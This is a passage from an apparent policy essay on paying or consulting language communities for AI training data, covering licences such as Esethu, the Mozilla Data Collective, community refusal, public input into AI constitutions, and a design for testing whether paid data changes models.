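Lelapa AI, a South African research lab, avoids this with its Esethu licence, which distinguishes only between African and other users. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the terms. Anyone may use the data for non-commercial research. Companies need a separate commercial licence, which is free for African companies. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if Africans hold the largest share of it. All the proceeds must go towards new data in isiXhosa, a South African language, or in other African languages if the partners agree. The speakers therefore earn wages for recording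 but no royalties.

The first dataset has ten hours of speech from eight people. Training on part of it cut a speech recognition system's word error rate from 35.6% to 31%, but the test used only 40 minutes of speech from two people. Rajab and colleagues also did not check whether the same amount of existing isiXhosa speech would have worked as well. The speakers were reading aloud from a government magazine, so the recordings capture their accents but express the government's opinions.

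Rajab and colleagues project that licence fees could expand the collection from ten hours to 893 within a year. They assume that monthly revenue starts at 1% of the original cost and grows by 20% a quarter. That would bring in about 16% of the original cost over the year, enough for fewer than two extra hours at the same hourly cost. A fund shouldn't expect a licence like this to pay for itself soon.

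Varied licences can also hinder the researchers these communities want to help. van Gassen (2026), in *Open but Incompatible*, audited more than 20 families of African-language datasets and found that some cannot legally be combined in one published collection. For example, one common licence requires adapted versions to carry the same terms, which allow commercial use, while another forbids commercial use. If a language has four small datasets under four different licences, researchers may be unable to combine them into one that is large enough to use. Communities could agree on shared terms for research and still keep separate conditions for big companies.

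### The Mozilla Data Collective

The Mozilla Data Collective is a marketplace where organisations set the conditions for using their data. They can give it away, set a price or approve each request. They keep the whole fee, and the buyer pays 5% on top. The Mozilla Foundation (2026), which has promised the marketplace up to $10 million, reported in May that more than 190 organisations were sharing over 600 datasets in more than 300 languages. The datasets include oral histories in Mada, from Cameroon, and Romansh newspapers from Switzerland.

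Paid datasets became available on 30 July 2026. Pangeanic (2026), a data company that joined at the launch, lists Karya and several commercial data suppliers among the first sellers. Its own datasets were not yet ready. Listing a Mada oral history on the marketplace doesn't guarantee that anyone will buy it. If someone does, the fee goes to the organisation that uploaded it, which may or may not share the money with the speakers.

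Its founder, EM Lewis-Jong, told Cullen (2026), in *Who Gets to Own the Data That Builds AI?*, that some dataset owners wanted large Western labs to pay, some wanted to know what a company would do with the data, and others would give data in return for free use of the model. A cash-only fund would suit just the first group. Lewis-Jong also says that contracts, access checks and user reports of misuse don't eliminate the risk of abuse.

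### Communities that prefer to refuse

Some communities don't want outside companies to have their data at any price. Te Hiku Media writes that by simply opening access to their data, Māori would "further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally in the modern world". New Zealand schools once punished children for speaking Māori, and people whose grandparents were punished may not want to buy the language back from a foreign company. Local developers also have a practical reason to refuse, because a big company with the same recordings could release a product first and take their customers.

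Other material is private or sacred. Far North District Council's *Tangata Whenua Data Privacy & IP Agreement Template*, a model contract from the same part of New Zealand, lets Māori groups keep maps and traditional knowledge as their exclusive property. A community might use it to keep the location of a burial ground out of public records, since no payment would make up for disclosure.

People may also withhold data while they wait for better terms. Rajab and colleagues describe a team that collected more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect spoken in Namibia, but did not release them because no licence would have benefited the people who supplied them.

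A community that refuses to share its data can still end up in models. OpenAI trained its speech recognition system Whisper partly on Māori audio from the web, and Te Hiku Media publicly criticised it for doing so. Refusing may also mean that models learn about the community mainly from outsiders. The community should weigh that drawback itself, so a levy that lets developers train on everything public should exempt material that a community holds in common. Money reserved for language work shouldn't depend on handing over data either, because poor communities would then have to sell what richer ones could afford to keep.

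Some contributors want neither payment nor secrecy. In *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?*, Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2025) argue for models built from material that people give willingly, as they do to Wikipedia. They acknowledge that volunteers' material may be biased and hard to check. People with spare time and good internet connections would probably supply most of it.

### A say in the principles

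The best evidence on giving the public a voice comes from an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. The researchers asked 1,002 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The sample roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Using Polis, an online tool for group discussion, participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on one another's statements. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, leaving 275.

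Polis divided the participants into two groups according to how they voted. The researchers then scored each statement:

group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

The researchers kept statements that scored about 0.72 or higher. Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. A statement that 98% of group A and 60% of group B agree with scores 0.59 (0.98 × 0.60) and fails, even though about 85% of all participants support it. Anthropic (2023) published the final list of 75 principles. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on being easy to understand and usable by people with disabilities.

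Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. The two did equally well on general knowledge and mathematics. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions in BBQ, a test for stereotypes. But on American opinion polls, its answers were two to three points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often.

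This result is less surprising given that participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which doesn't answer polls the way people do. A community's opinions are therefore a poor substitute for asking its members how they want a model to behave.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The consensus score partly answers this objection, since a large group can't outvote a smaller one that Polis has identified. But Polis found only two groups among a thousand people. If it had put ten speakers of a small language in a group of 350, and all ten rejected a statement, they would lower that group's agreement by less than three percentage points. Small communities need their own process, or at least reserved places in a larger one.

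OpenAI has since consulted people in more countries but given them less direct power. In *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of an AI model applying OpenAI's written rules. Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the rules, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of them. The participants had to read English and did not vote on the final proposals. OpenAI did not measure whether the changes altered a model's behaviour.

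Anthropic staff led the writing of the company's current principles, *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), with contributions from several Claude models and comments from outside reviewers. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* criticises the constitution for leaving the final decision to the company on questions that belong to the public. Anthropic (2026) has also surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI, but the respondents did not vote on the principles.

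*Living constitutions* (2026), a newer proposal for models that countries build for themselves, suggests recording disagreement instead of trying to resolve it. Each provision would be marked as settled, contested or underdetermined. A Yoruba document might mark respect for elders as settled and kneeling to greet them as contested, so the model would describe both views of kneeling. In simulations, the process still worked when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, provided that three-quarters of the smaller deliberating body acted in good faith. Nobody has yet tried it with real people, whose good or bad faith may be harder to classify.

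If the aim is to change a model's values, giving people a say looks like a better use of money than compensating them. Paying 1,000 people $20 an hour for two hours would cost $40,000, and Huang and colleagues' experiment shows that principles from a group that size can measurably change a model. But a government can much more easily make a company pay a levy than adopt other people's principles. In the United States, rules about the content of an AI constitution would conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech, as McMullan and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* A fund could reasonably offer developers a discount on the levy for voluntarily running a public process, and pay for interpreters and the participants' time.

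### How to judge a scheme

Finding out whether a scheme changes models requires a comparison that somebody plans before the first payment:

1. The developer records its data mix, including the language, region, genre and source of its pretraining text and post-training examples. An auditor keeps a dated copy.
2. An independent laboratory trains a small model on a sample of that mix.
3. It trains a second model in which the paid data replaces an equal amount of general text, and a third in which unpaid text in the same language replaces the same amount. All three get the same post-training.
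4. It repeats each training run several times to average out random differences.
5. People from the community write separate, secret tests of knowledge and norms.

Huang and colleagues' two models are a good pattern for testing the effect of wider representation, because they differed in only one respect. Norway's retraining project suggests that a public body could afford such a test.

The knowledge test might include a question about what a family serves at a naming ceremony. The norms test should use requests for everyday advice that don't name the community, and community members should judge the answers. An AI judge could evaluate more answers. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), GPT-5.2 ranks models' answers against each of the 75 public principles, and a community could supply its own. Its members would still need to check a sample, because the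 judge may have the same habits the test is meant to detect.

Suppose the small model answers 40% of the knowledge questions correctly before the scheme, 55% with the paid data and 52% with an equal amount of unpaid data. Any text in the language would apparently have added 12 of the 15 points, so the paid source accounts for only three. If the paid data cost $300,000, that is $100,000 a point, rather than the $20,000 you get by counting all 15. Agreement with local norms rises only from 50% to 51%, so the scheme has probably not changed the model's values.

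Even the three-point difference might be due to chance. With 1,000 questions, two equally good models can easily differ by four points, and with 5,000 they can differ by about two. The laboratory can narrow these margins by giving both models the same questions.

The right credit also depends on whether developers would have used the unpaid text without the scheme. If so, crediting the paid data with three points is fair. If the unpaid text was in an archive that nobody planned to open, the paid data deserves credit for all 15, although the fund should ask whether opening the archive would have been cheaper. For a language with no other text, the third model cannot be built, so the fund has to rely on the comparison with the first.

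If the norms score hardly moved, the laboratory could train a fourth model before giving up, with the same budget spent on example answers written by the community. If that model reached 60% on norms, the fund should move money from collecting text to writing answers.

### What developers would have to show

Tests on a small model can show what the data could do, but not whether a developer used it. An auditor would need to know how much of the paid text passed the developer's filters, how many times the model trained on it, and what the developer removed to make room for it. For post-training, they would need the languages and origins of the example answers, the instructions to raters, and the written principles. The auditor should also run the same tests on the developer's released models from before and after the change, though other differences between versions would make that comparison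 less reliable.

Developers will object that these records are trade secrets, and some contain users' private conversations. An auditor could inspect them on the developer's premises and publish only totals, such as the number of Yoruba tokens and the share that came from paid sources. Lewis-Jong points out that Article 53 of the EU's AI Act already makes companies account for how they got their data. A public summary of sources would not be enough for this test because it wouldn't show how much weight each community's text had in training. Developers should have to start keeping the first record before the levy begins, since nobody can reliably reconstruct an old data mix once a developer has changed its filters and deleted the files.
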